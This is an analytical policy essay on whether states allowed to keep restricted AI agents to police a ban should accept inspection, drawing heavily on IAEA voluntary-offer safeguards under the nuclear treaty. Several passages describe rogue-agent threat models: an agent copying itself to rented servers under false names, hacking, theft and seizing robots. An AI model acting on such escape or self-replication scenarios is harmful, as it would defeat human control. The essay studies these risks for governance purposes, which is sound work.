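# Inspecting the Enforcers: Verification Duties of Those Allowed to Keep AI Agents Denied to Others

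## Two-tier rules for AI agents and the question of inspecting the enforcers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions in the world, such as running code or operating accounts, with little human direction. For example, a shopkeeper might tell an agent to find new customers, and it might then spend a week writing emails, opening accounts and buying advertisements. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent. Several writers on AI risk fear that people could lose control of a very capable agent, or use one against their enemies, and they have proposed international limits on building such systems.

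A ban on certain AI agents needs someone to catch those who break it. One possible arrangement is a two-tier regime, which lets a few named parties keep what it forbids to everyone else. These parties, the enforcers, would be states or bodies allowed to keep restricted AI agents in order to police the ban. Excluded states, which have accepted the ban or are subject to it, may not hold such agents. They would have to trust the enforcers to behave well unless they could check, and the dispute is over whether the enforcers owe them a way to do so.

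### Services in place of agents

Some writers doubt that the world needs general agents at all. Drexler (2019) developed this view at length in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Earlier writing on advanced AI had mostly imagined a single mind-like machine with its own goals, but Drexler started from the services AI companies were already selling, such as translation, speech recognition and search. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a page on the forum LessWrong, defines an AI service as one that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources, in bounded time. The kind of agent that causes worry pursues an open-ended goal indefinitely.

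Drexler's main example is translation, a task that ends once the system has turned one text into another. A superb translation system might need to know more psychology, law and chemistry than any living person, but that knowledge alone would not make it plan anything beyond the text it is translating.

The harder step is from many narrow services to something as capable as a general agent. Drexler argues that AI can take over the tasks involved in building AI systems, as it can other tasks. Once it has taken over enough of them, developers have a service that builds new services on request, and the whole collection can do whatever a general agent could have done without any one system holding a broad goal. In cancer research, for example, separate systems would suggest experiments, analyse data and compare research proposals, rather than one machine being told to find a cure. People would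 keep the decisions on funding, live experiments and clinical use that law and institutional rules already reserve for them. Drexler adds that this approach lets developers test a stable product thoroughly before they release it and have independently built systems check one another's work.

He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he counted stable agents with a narrow task among the services. He also recognized that the services he described would make dangerous agents easier to build, since they include building AI systems, and he thought somebody would probably build a general agent unless others actively prevented it. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that came to dominate the field after 2019, blur the boundary further because a developer can run the same trained model as a translator or as an agent. A ban on agents would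 therefore have to govern how people run models as well as which models they train.

### Why a ban might leave a few agents in place

Drexler argued that general agents would add little to what services can do, but he did not call for a ban on them. If states did ban them, the ban would have to hold against everyone, and people evade bans on digital goods and the hardware behind them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites one network, broken up by the US Department of Justice, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

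How much a single leak matters depends on what one agent can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the most pessimistic assessment, that one person releasing one capable, unsafeguarded agent is enough to cause a loss of control. The evidence for this is thin so far. The paper's example, ChaosGPT, was instructed by its maker to cause harm and accomplished nothing. The rest of the argument is extrapolation that a far more capable successor, instructed to survive and spread, might copy the hacking and cryptocurrency theft that North Korea has used to take billions, and later seize robots to act in the physical world.

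A milder scenario better explains the wish for enforcers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a hypothetical future in which a rogue AI system carries out a cyberattack that takes down critical infrastructure and kills hundreds of people. Governments then shut down and delete every copy of the system, and the scenario turns to diplomacy without explaining how they did it. Such a program could copy itself to rented servers in a dozen countries and stay there under another name. Removing it would mean searching networks that belong to other people, recognising the disguised program, getting into each machine and deleting the copy before it made another. Each step would depend on the result of the last, and the hunt might move too fast for people to direct every step. By the definition above, a tool that could do this is itself an agent, so a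 world that had forbidden agents might still want a few parties to keep some.

Drexler would probably resist part of this. He sketched a way to hold dangerous agents in check through preparation. Defenders would stage design contests between simulated attackers and defenders, install well-resourced protection in advance, watch for physical capabilities that could become threatening, and keep countermeasures ready. Because nobody opposes them while they prepare, they could gain an enormous advantage in resources. People would choose the strategy at their own pace, and machines would handle only the tactical moves that need speed. If all of this worked, bounded security services might do the policing, and the exemption for agents could shrink to very little. But the sketch is abstract, and Drexler grants that tactical situations may require superhuman speed and quality. Much depends on whether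 anyone can divide the pursuit of a fleeing agent into bounded tasks, which remains an open question.

### The power to stop is also the power to attack

An enforcer that can enter any computer in the world to delete a rogue agent can use the same access to read a rival's war plans or switch off a power station. Drexler recognised the general problem. Systems that states call defensive often have offensive uses, and deterrence openly relies on offensive weapons. This creates what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations look to its neighbours like preparations for attack, and they arm in response. Drexler imagined "impartial, genuinely defensive security services" as an answer, but left open who would run them.

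A two-tier regime makes the dilemma worse in one respect. Drexler borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a superpower, an ability the rest of the world cannot match, and argues that superintelligence alone would not confer one in a well-prepared world. An exemption for enforcers would make superpowers more likely, because the law would require excluded states to give up the systems they might have used to defend themselves against an enforcer. An enforcer could benefit from this without attacking anyone. A government that knows another state could freeze its banks overnight has a reason to give way in a trade dispute, even if nobody has made a threat.

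The enforcers would probably be the United States and China. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, gathers figures on where the specialised chips for AI are. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large clusters of such chips, and China has about 15 percent. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions that offer these chips, and the United States and China together have 49 such regions, against 52 for everyone else. Gomes writes about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He argues that restricting them without offering a supervised alternative makes poorer countries more dependent on foreign providers and drives use to places where nobody is monitoring it. His concern about dependence also applies to two-tier rules for agents, because most excluded states would rely for protection on one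 of two rivals, both of which could do them serious harm.

### What an inspector could check

In verification, one party checks that another is keeping an agreed rule. It usually begins with a declaration, in which the party being checked states what it holds or does. Monitoring is the ongoing collection of information, often by instruments or from routine records. Inspection is verification by people or instruments with access to the inspected party's sites, equipment or records.

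*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses income tax to separate rule-setting, enforcement and verification. The tax code sets the rule, while withheld wages and fines are part of enforcement. Verification includes a shopkeeper's tax return, which is a declaration, the wage reports that employers file through the year, which allow monitoring, and an auditor's check of receipts, which is an inspection. The paper also points out that verification has no benchmark where the rule is unclear. The rule for enforcers would be something like "defensive use only", and until somebody writes down what that phrase permits, an inspector has nothing to compare the facts with.

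The comparison with tax fails in one respect, because a court can compel a shopkeeper to open the books, but nobody could readily compel a state that holds the world's strongest agents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, operates with the consent of the states it inspects and cannot enforce anything on its own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that an equivalent agency for AI would face similar constraints.

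An inspector of AI agents might check who holds them, how many there are and how capable they are, or what their holders use them for. Most published schemes concentrate on holdings and capability, because inspectors can count chips, data centres and training runs. A count may be enough for excluded states, which are in breach if they have a restricted agent at all. But enforcers are allowed to have agents, so a count shows very little about whether they are following the rules. The argument about inspecting enforcers is therefore mainly about how they use their agents.

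Use is also the hardest of these to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of land-based missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Trained inspectors could tell them apart because they carried different warheads, a physical difference that could be measured against an objective standard. AI has no comparable measurement for harm that has yet to happen. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a neural network's inner workings, is not mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept. Agents are harder still to check, because two enforcers might run exactly the same file while one scans for rogue programs and the other maps a neighbour's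 electricity grid. The difference lies in each agent's instructions, access and record of actions, so examining the file would not reveal it.

### The "NPT for AI" as a two-tier scheme

The most detailed proposal resembling a two-tier regime for AI concerns chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids nuclear weapons to all parties except the five states that had already tested one. It proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards for the largest AI projects, monitor compliance and spread the benefits. To support the agency, members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

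The scheme depends on only a few countries making these chips. The supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and several stages have a single supplier. An estimate that Belfield helped to produce puts advanced AI chips at fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so the controls would not affect ordinary computing. New generations of chips arrive so quickly that a stockpile soon loses its value, which gives the exporters lasting leverage.

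Belfield does place duties on the leading states. They would have to regulate their own companies, apply the agency's standards at home, keep track of their chips and refrain from excessively risky training runs. The agency could monitor data centres remotely, with cryptographic methods that do not reveal the content of the computation, and might eventually send inspectors to examine randomly chosen chips for tampering. On paper this is more equal than the nuclear treaty, which spared the five weapon states the full inspection it required of everyone else. A state can also move from one tier to the other by coming into compliance. In practice the sanction falls unevenly, since losing access to chips frightens a country that imports all of them much more than it frightens the United States. (No single country controls the whole chain, so partners could in principle withhold their part from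 a leading state that misbehaved.)

The last of Belfield's institutions is a US-led project with allies and companies that might in time conduct most or all of the largest training runs. China would stay outside, and Belfield thinks the agency itself would more likely consist of US allies without China. To reassure rivals, the project could share redacted risk assessments with them and become a site for monitoring and inspection, as in arms control. Belfield says only that the project "could" do these things, whereas the chip rules are conditions of membership. His one argument about use is that a rival would have less fear of a surprise attack from a joint project, because one leader could not easily bring allies and companies into such a plan in secret. That is a real safeguard, but it relies on insiders objecting. He also expects Washington to be the primary decision-maker and allies to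 be consulted without a formal vote, so insiders could do little more than walk out.

He anticipates the complaint that the chip agreement, like the NPT, would unfairly allow some states a dangerous capability and deny it to others. He replies that US export controls already shut some states out, and the agreement would at least give them a way to regain access. This is a fair answer to a state that wants chips, but it doesn't address a state's worry about what the leaders do with their own systems.

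### No explicit proposal, and no regime

A limited search found no author who explicitly proposes an enforcer tier for agents, in which a few parties keep restricted agents in order to hunt illegal ones. Related proposals contain parts of the idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes close on enforcement. Members of a coalition would limit the training of AI systems and could act together against a rogue project they discovered, but the paper does not mention agents set aside for this purpose. Drexler describes security services but no privileged group that owns them. Belfield does describe a privileged group, though it has no agents for policing.

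*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests a reason to avoid such a tier altogether. It describes a regime in which states ban training above a threshold of computing power and verify one another's compliance. It argues for intervening at training because, once a catastrophically dangerous system exists, governments would have to watch what people run on even small clusters of chips, and containment may become prohibitively difficult. An enforcer's agents would be such systems, and somebody could steal or copy them. A supporter of enforcers would answer that the danger arrives anyway as soon as one cheat succeeds, and that by then it is too late to start building a defence. Neither side has a real example to support its argument.

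No two-tier regime for AI agents existed in early October 2026, and that year's talks between Washington and Beijing had not produced one. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines had asked governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. In August 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* still treated a binding agreement as something for the future. Its survey also shows that many of the states likely to be excluded have little ability to detect a breach. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the European Union's can act on what it finds. The absolute prohibitions bear most directly on an international agreement, but their breaches are the least likely to come to light. If these states cannot police a ban at home, outsiders would end up doing it for them, and the outsiders' conduct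 would matter all the more. Experience with the nuclear treaty is the closest thing to a record of how privileged states behave under such an arrangement and what inspection they will accept.

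## Full inspection and voluntary-offer inspection under the nuclear treaty

The NPT's five weapon states, which all tested a bomb before 1967, are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-weapon state and must accept IAEA accounting checks and inspections, known as safeguards, on all of its nuclear material. The weapon states are exempt, but all five have opened some civil plants to inspectors, on terms they had considerable influence over.

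### What a non-weapon state must accept

According to Kerr and Nikitin's 2017 memorandum for the US Congress, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, Article III of the treaty requires each non-weapon state to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement of indefinite duration with the IAEA. These agreements, also called full-scope safeguards agreements, follow a model text, INFCIRC/153. According to the IAEA's *More on Safeguards agreements*, the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, whether on its own territory or under its control elsewhere. The IAEA has both the right and the obligation to apply these safeguards, so it can't exempt a country because the country is friendly or the budget is tight.

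Nuclear material here means mainly uranium and plutonium. Inspectors worry most about two kinds of civil plant, because either can produce material for the core of a bomb. Enrichment plants raise the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

The accounting routine is easiest to follow in a weapon state's agreement. *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*, a 1988 article in the IAEA's bulletin by von Baeckmann, then an adviser in the agency's safeguards department, reports that these agreements largely reproduce the standard text. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2018) sets out the steps in full.

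The state first declares all the material the agreement covers, in a report due to the IAEA within thirty days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also describes the layout of each plant, which the IAEA uses to divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones such as a storeroom or a processing hall where whatever goes in or out can be measured. If the state thinks a design is especially sensitive, inspectors have to read it on the state's premises and leave the papers there. The IAEA may not pass what it learns to other governments, so a worried neighbour receives the IAEA's conclusion and has to trust the evidence behind it.

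The operator records every batch of nuclear material that enters or leaves an area and keeps the records for at least five years. The state reports each month's changes within thirty days of the month's end. From time to time the operator also counts and measures all the material present. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, take their own measurements and samples, and may seal containers so they can tell whether anyone has opened them.

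Material unaccounted for is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and closing stock. Some gap is normal because powder sticks to pipes and no scale is perfect. The IAEA therefore states the gap for each area together with the limits of accuracy of the measurements, and the gap matters if it is larger than error can explain.

These inspections are meant to detect promptly the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material from peaceful use. A significant quantity is roughly the amount needed to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA has long set it at eight kilograms for plutonium. How soon inspectors must detect a diversion depends on how quickly the state could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA Director General's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how analysts now identify each route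 by which a given state could obtain a bomb's worth of material and estimate how long it would take. They group the routes into those of two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more. Short routes, and routes through enrichment, reprocessing or separated plutonium, get more inspection.

Full-scope safeguards are comprehensive in coverage, but inspection effort varies widely. At the end of June 2025, 99 states with little or no nuclear material had a protocol that suspends many of the usual provisions. For the 13 of them still on the older version, the IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion. Three non-weapon states in the treaty had not yet brought the compulsory agreement into force. The weapon states' privilege is that they can choose what the system covers.

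### The pledges of December 1967

While diplomats were drafting the treaty, several industrial states without nuclear weapons complained that inspection would hurt their companies. According to von Baeckmann, they feared extra costs, industrial espionage and the exposure of confidential contracts, while their competitors in the weapon states would not face these burdens.

President Lyndon Johnson answered them on 2 December 1967, in a speech for the 25th anniversary of the first sustained fission reaction. He said the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". Once safeguards applied under the treaty, he would let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those "with direct national security significance". Two days later a British minister made a similar offer in the House of Commons, also with an exception only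 for national security. Presidents Nixon and Ford renewed the American promise.

Johnson offered to share a burden, not to let anyone check what the United States did with its bombs, and the states he was trying to win over had not complained about the lack of such checks. Britain declared in the preamble to its agreement that it wanted to show non-weapon states they "would not be placed at a commercial disadvantage". The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, explains the American agreement in nearly the same way, as does its British counterpart, ONR, in *Voluntary Offer Agreement*.

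Diplomats in Vienna found further uses for the idea soon after 1968. Inspectors could train in the most modern plants, and the IAEA could check a shipment between a weapon state and a non-weapon state at both ends. Von Baeckmann also lists avoiding discrimination between the civil industries of weapon and non-weapon states, a more general form of the commercial argument.

Whether the offers worked is harder to establish. Von Baeckmann had "no doubt" that they persuaded certain countries to accept safeguards, and cites a declaration that West Germany made when it signed the treaty. But he was describing his own employer's work, and one declaration is weak evidence. The order of events is consistent with his claim, since the complaint came before the offer and the offer before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Johnson and the British had also been careful to promise nothing until others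 were under inspection, and Britain signed its agreement only in 1976, after several major non-weapon states had concluded theirs.

### Five agreements

A voluntary-offer agreement is one under which a weapon state lists facilities that the IAEA may choose to inspect. There are five.

| State | Signed | In force | What the state puts forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 6 September 1976 (successor signed 7 June 2018) | August 1978 (first agreement) | All material in civil use, with exclusions for national security only |
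| United States | 18 November 1977 | 9 December 1980 | All facilities except those with direct national security significance |
| France | 27 July 1978 | 12 September 1981 | Material that France designates |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 21 February 1985 | 10 June 1985 | Peaceful facilities that the state designates |
| China | 20 September 1988 | 18 September 1989 | Peaceful facilities that the state designates |

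The government sends the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA picks the ones it wants to inspect and can change its choice later. It cannot pick a facility that the government left off the list, and it usually has neither the money nor the desire to pick more than a handful of those on it.

The government may also remove a facility from the list, or take material out of a plant that inspectors are visiting, as long as it notifies the IAEA. Under the Soviet agreement, reproduced in IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985), safeguards on the material end once the state has given notice. Britain may make such withdrawals only for reasons of national security, but the British government decides what those reasons are. The American agreement lets the United States remove a facility without advance notice in exceptional circumstances.

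Inspectors in a non-weapon state look for diversion to weapons. A weapon state may withdraw material from a safeguarded plant if it gives notice, so inspectors there look for withdrawal "except as provided for" in the agreement. They can therefore catch a government that removes plutonium without giving notice, whether by oversight or to hide the removal, but it is difficult to see why a government would hide something it is free to do openly.

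Once the IAEA has selected a plant, it inspects it much as it would a plant anywhere else. The American and Soviet agreements commit the IAEA to the procedures it uses on similar material in similar plants in non-weapon states. The Chinese agreement, reproduced in IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), omits this comparison and refers only to the IAEA's own procedures. The difference probably matters little in practice, because those procedures also follow the standard model.

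The larger difference between the five is whether civil facilities are eligible for inspection by default. In Britain and the United States they are, apart from those the government excludes, so a new enrichment plant in England is eligible unless ministers invoke national security. France, Russia and China add only the facilities they choose, so a comparable plant in China is not eligible until Beijing offers it. The Soviet Union described its offer as an act of good will covering "some" of its peaceful facilities, namely several power stations and research reactors. That description did not include enrichment and reprocessing plants, which are best suited to making bomb material.

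France had asked for this kind of freedom from the start. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)519* (1977) records the French position that any agreement should reflect the country's special situation as a military nuclear power. The resulting agreement, published in the IAEA's *Texte de l'Accord conclu le 27 juillet 1978 entre la France* (1981), lets France delete entries from its list at any time, without the national security condition in the British text. France was also outside the NPT when it signed its agreement, as was China, which acceded to the treaty in March 1992 according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so neither had treaty partners to reassure as the United States and Britain did.

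The preamble to China's voluntary-offer agreement mentions promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy and supporting the aims of the IAEA, but not persuading other countries to accept safeguards. Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013), an otherwise useful history of Johnson's promise, attributes that motive to all five preambles, but only four include it.

The agreements also differ in how firmly they bind the IAEA and how easily they can be ended. The IAEA has both a right and an obligation to see that safeguards are applied in Britain and France, but only the right in the other three weapon states. Either party can end the British, American, Soviet or Chinese agreement on six months' notice after consulting the other. A non-weapon state would in effect have to leave the NPT to end its agreement.

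### Additional protocols

Ordinary safeguards concentrate on nuclear material that a state has declared. A government could account for all of that material and still build a secret plant elsewhere, so in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model "additional protocol" to help inspectors look for undeclared activities. States that adopt it supply more information about their nuclear activities and allow inspectors to visit places beyond the usual measuring points, which is called complementary access.

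Non-weapon states can decline the Additional Protocol, and a fair number have, but one that signs has to accept every provision. The IAEA lets weapon states choose which measures to accept. All five had protocols in force by 2017, and the contents vary widely. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) compares them. The American protocol provides for complementary access similar to that in non-weapon states, and the United States was the first weapon state to host such a visit. The British and French protocols allow it in a more limited form. The Russian and Chinese protocols have no provision for it, so the IAEA has only the information those governments send.

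Even the American Additional Protocol can't serve the same purpose as, say, Japan's. Complementary access helps inspectors find out whether a state is secretly working on a bomb. A weapon state openly has a weapons programme, and its weapons sites are closed to the IAEA. Inspectors can use visits to test the accuracy of its civil declaration, but they have no secret weapons programme to rule out.

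### One batch of plutonium in two countries

Suppose that a reprocessing plant separates eight kilograms of plutonium and sends it to a factory that mixes plutonium with uranium to make reactor fuel. The factory began the year with 40 kilograms of plutonium. It receives the eight, ships 30 kilograms in finished fuel, and should have 18 left. (All the quantities here are invented for the example.)

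If the factory is in a non-weapon state, both plants are under safeguards. Operators at each end record the transfer, the government reports it, and inspectors can check one record against the other. At the end of the year the staff count 17.9 kilograms. The gap is 0.1 kilograms, which is within measurement error if the measurements are accurate to within 0.3 kilograms. The IAEA can conclude that the plutonium is still in peaceful use.

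Suppose the government secretly sends the batch to a weapons laboratory. The count comes to 9.9 kilograms, leaving a gap of 8.1 kilograms that no measuring error could explain. The factory might pretend that the batch never arrived, but the reprocessing plant's shipping record would contradict it. If both plants falsified their books, the missing plutonium could still show up as a gap at the reprocessing plant, where inspectors take their own measurements. The government could not lawfully send the plutonium to any plant in the country without the IAEA learning of it.

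Material accounting becomes less effective as plants get larger. A factory that handled a tonne of plutonium a year and measured it to within one percent could be off by ten kilograms, more than enough for a bomb. This is one reason inspectors also rely on seals and cameras. A small theft from a very large plant is a problem even under full-scope safeguards.

In a weapon state, whether the IAEA checks the batch depends first on whether the factory is on the government's list of facilities offered for inspection. If it isn't, the IAEA will probably hear nothing about the batch. If the factory is listed but the IAEA hasn't selected it, the IAEA may receive reports without inspecting. In Britain, for instance, ONR sends the IAEA accounting reports and basic design information for every facility on the list, so the eight kilograms would appear in the IAEA's records, but no inspector would have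 measured them.

If the IAEA has selected the factory, its inspectors do the same work as before and find the same gap of 0.1 kilograms. The government then gives notice that it is withdrawing eight kilograms of plutonium, and the operator records the withdrawal, leaving ten kilograms on the books. The inspectors count 9.9 kilograms, so the gap is still 0.1. A lorry takes the withdrawn plutonium to a weapons plant without anyone breaking a rule, and the accounts still balance.

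The IAEA words its annual finding to allow for withdrawals. For 2022, Hiroshima for Global Peace reports, it concluded that the material in selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states had stayed in peaceful activities "or had been withdrawn as provided for in the agreements". It added that there had been no withdrawals from the selected facilities in France, Russia and Britain. It did not say the same of China and the United States, which suggests that at least one of them withdrew material. The purpose may have been innocent, but other states cannot tell from the IAEA's conclusion.

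Foreign ownership of the plutonium adds a further complication. Some commercial contracts for reprocessing in France and Britain specify IAEA safeguards, and weapon states had also accepted inspection of particular material under older agreements. The voluntary-offer agreements generally suspend those older agreements, on condition that the material under safeguards is always at least equivalent in amount and composition to what the older ones would have covered. A government could therefore meet the obligation with a different eight kilograms, and the IAEA could vouch for an equivalent stock but not for the particular batch.

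A clean result for the batch would also reveal little about the country. In a non-weapon state, each plant's result contributes to a judgement on the whole state, because the agreement covers all its nuclear material. A weapon state also has military plutonium that the IAEA never sees, so inspectors can account accurately for the material in a civil factory without knowing whether the arsenal is growing. Inspectors of AI enforcers would face much the same problem if each enforcer chose which of its agents they could examine and could withdraw an agent from inspection by sending a letter.

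### Nine facilities in 1986, ten in 2022

The planners never expected inspectors to visit every civil plant in the weapon states, because the cost would have been enormous. Von Baeckmann recalls an early suggestion that the IAEA should spend between a fifth and a third of what full coverage would take. By 1988, its spending had never reached that level.

In 1986 the IAEA spent about 900 inspection days in the weapon states, against about 7,400 in non-weapon states, so roughly 11 percent of the total went to four of the world's largest nuclear industries. (China's agreement didn't yet exist.) The inspections covered nine facilities:

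- in the United States, a fuel factory and two power reactors
- in Britain, an enrichment plant, a pond for used fuel and a plutonium store
- in France, the used-fuel pond of a reprocessing plant
- in the Soviet Union, one power reactor and one research reactor.

The IAEA devoted most of its effort to material that the weapon states already had to place under safeguards because of earlier agreements. After that it preferred plants of advanced design, where it could train inspectors and develop techniques, and plants that mattered in international competition. At the British enrichment plant, which was useful on both counts, it developed a "yes/no" test for whether pipes carrying uranium gas contained highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs. Von Baeckmann counts this among the successes, and it is an example of inspectors learning something in a privileged state that can help them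 elsewhere.

The 2022 list in Hiroshima for Global Peace is hardly longer, although it covers five states. It has ten facilities under safeguards: a power reactor and an enrichment plant in China; a fuel factory, a reprocessing plant and an enrichment plant in France; an enrichment plant and two stores in Britain; and one store each in Russia and the United States. The list includes any facility that contained safeguarded material, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 1986 list of places where inspections took place. The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections it carries out in weapon states, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 900 days.

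The scope of a voluntary-offer agreement is a poor guide to how much the IAEA inspects in practice. The United States has one of the two widest agreements, and by 2009 the NRC counted more than 200 of its licensed facilities that had been added to the eligible list since 1977. In 2022 the IAEA had one American storage site under safeguards. France, which had insisted on choosing which facilities to offer, had three, all of types that handle material in bulk.

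This is mostly because inspection costs money, and inspecting one more civil plant in a country that already has nuclear weapons provides little information. Arms Control Wonk reports that under Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA until 2009, the standing answer to requests for more inspections was that there had to be a specific benefit or a member state willing to pay. Some cases met that test. The United States paid the IAEA to verify the dilution of highly enriched uranium into ordinary reactor fuel, and one of two enrichment plants that Russia supplied to China came under safeguards because Russia had made that a term of the sale.

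The cost of full inspection is uncertain, but every estimate is large. In 1996 the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that covering all the nuclear material at about 875 locations in the weapon states, India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 inspection days a year, more than four times the 8,200 the IAEA was then using for its entire workload. After President Clinton proposed a treaty in 1993 to end the production of material for weapons, the IAEA calculated privately that covering only the civil activities of the weapon states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. In 2013 people in Vienna put the cost of verifying such a treaty at about three times that budget, perhaps over $300 million a year. Cheaper methods have appeared since the 1990s, so these totals could be too high. There has been little reason to find out, because most IAEA members,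 rich and poor, were unwilling to pay for more inspection in the weapon states.

The IAEA's newer way of planning inspections starts from the routes a state could take to a bomb. By mid-2025 the agency had applied it to 45 non-weapon states. It has not yet applied it to the voluntary-offer states, which it said it would consider later. It is not clear what the analysis would mean for a state that already has nuclear weapons.

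Von Baeckmann acknowledged that inspection in weapon states "does not make a direct contribution to non-proliferation". He and Arms Control Wonk agree that this would change if the weapon states accepted a limit on their own arsenals, such as a ban on making more bomb material. A civil reprocessing plant would then be a place where they might cheat, and inspecting it would be worth the money. Without a limit, a weapon state has nothing to violate. AI enforcers, by contrast, would presumably be bound by a rule to use their agents only for defence. The few inspections in weapon states are therefore good evidence of how little privileged states will accept when no rule binds them, but weaker evidence that inspecting an enforcer bound by one would be pointless.

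### What the agreements never covered

None of the five agreements covers nuclear warheads, the material inside them, government stocks for making more, or plants that do military work. The British and American texts exclude all of these on national-security grounds, and the other three governments do not offer them for inspection. Johnson had already made the same exclusion in his speech, so the weapon states did not break a promise here.

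Under these arrangements, the IAEA came closest to the military side when it inspected material that was leaving military use. The United States paid for safeguards on the diluted uranium and on nuclear material it no longer needed for defence. It had decided to give up this material before inspectors arrived, and their job was to confirm that the material did not return to military use. A separate effort sought to let inspectors examine weapon material that was still secret.

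The inspectors who visited the British plutonium store in 1986 could weigh the plutonium there and compare it with the records. Their job did not include finding out how much plutonium Britain had put into warheads or whether it was making more warheads, so states that relied on their work could not learn either from them.

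## How far unequal inspection fed distrust among non-weapon states

Non-weapon states complained about the weapon states' exemption from inspection before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) existed, but only one of their major complaints was mainly about inspection. In the 1960s West Germany, Japan and Italy worried about what inspection would do to their nuclear industries, a concern that has largely faded. India refused in 1968 to give up the right to a weapon that China was free to keep. Many members have objected for decades that the weapon states are slow to disarm, and since 1997 a few have declined to accept tougher inspection of their own plants. This history gives only limited support to the view that unequal inspection bred distrust, which people who cite the NPT as a warning against two-tier rules often hold.

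### The industrial complaint, 1967 to 1975

A formerly secret American history of the negotiations, released by the State Department (2018), covers the early complaints in detail. It reports the allies' views second-hand, through American officials' summaries of what foreign diplomats told them.

In September 1967 NATO's members discussed a Soviet draft of the treaty's inspection article, which bound non-weapon states only. Italy's ambassador objected that the article was discriminatory. Roberto Gaja, a senior official in the Italian foreign ministry, told the Americans that Italy's constitution forbade treaties imposing obligations without an adequate return. He also worried about France, which did not intend to sign. If the treaty weakened Euratom, the European body that already inspected civil nuclear plants in its member states, France might escape inspection altogether and attract nuclear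 investment that would otherwise go elsewhere. An American official doubted that investors would behave like that.

Japan had already voluntarily put its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, but in November 1967 its officials told a visiting American team that Japanese industry feared industrial espionage and that they could not accept a treaty that obstructed research. The Americans answered that IAEA inspectors had caused little trouble in the United States and that President Johnson planned to open American civil plants to them. The Japanese welcomed this but were not entirely satisfied, and asked for a general review of safeguards once the treaty took effect.

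In these exchanges, Japanese firms wanted their American competitors to bear the same inspection burden. The allies were not accusing the weapon states of cheating.

The obvious remedy was to inspect everybody, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. American officials told Italy that insisting on universal inspection would block the whole article. They told India, more discreetly, that a universal duty would deter one party whose membership was essential. When Romania asked in March 1968 for effective controls on nuclear and non-nuclear signatories alike, they gave the same answer and added that Romania would be no safer even if Moscow did accept inspection. The American delegation in Geneva had also advised against stating in the treaty that safeguards would not apply in weapon states, because this would "raise awkward questions" about those states' uninspected activities.

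### What the British and American offers achieved

Canada is the clearest sign that the voluntary offers changed a government's position. At the NATO meeting of 13 September 1967, its representative said Canada would reconsider its objection to discriminatory safeguards if the United States and Britain publicly undertook to accept safeguards on their own peaceful activities. Johnson gave the American undertaking less than three months later. At the same NATO meeting, West Germany's ambassador counted the expected offer in favour of the American draft, though he still had other objections.

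When West Germany signed the treaty on 28 November 1969, it stressed the "vital importance" it attached to the British and American assurances, "with a view to ensuring equal opportunities in the economic and scientific fields", and hoped that other weapon states would give similar ones. This was the eighteenth of nineteen points in its statement, which appears in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020), a page published by an association of lawyers opposed to nuclear weapons. When West Germany ratified the treaty in May 1975, it repeated the point and said it understood that safeguards would not put German industry at a disadvantage in international competition.

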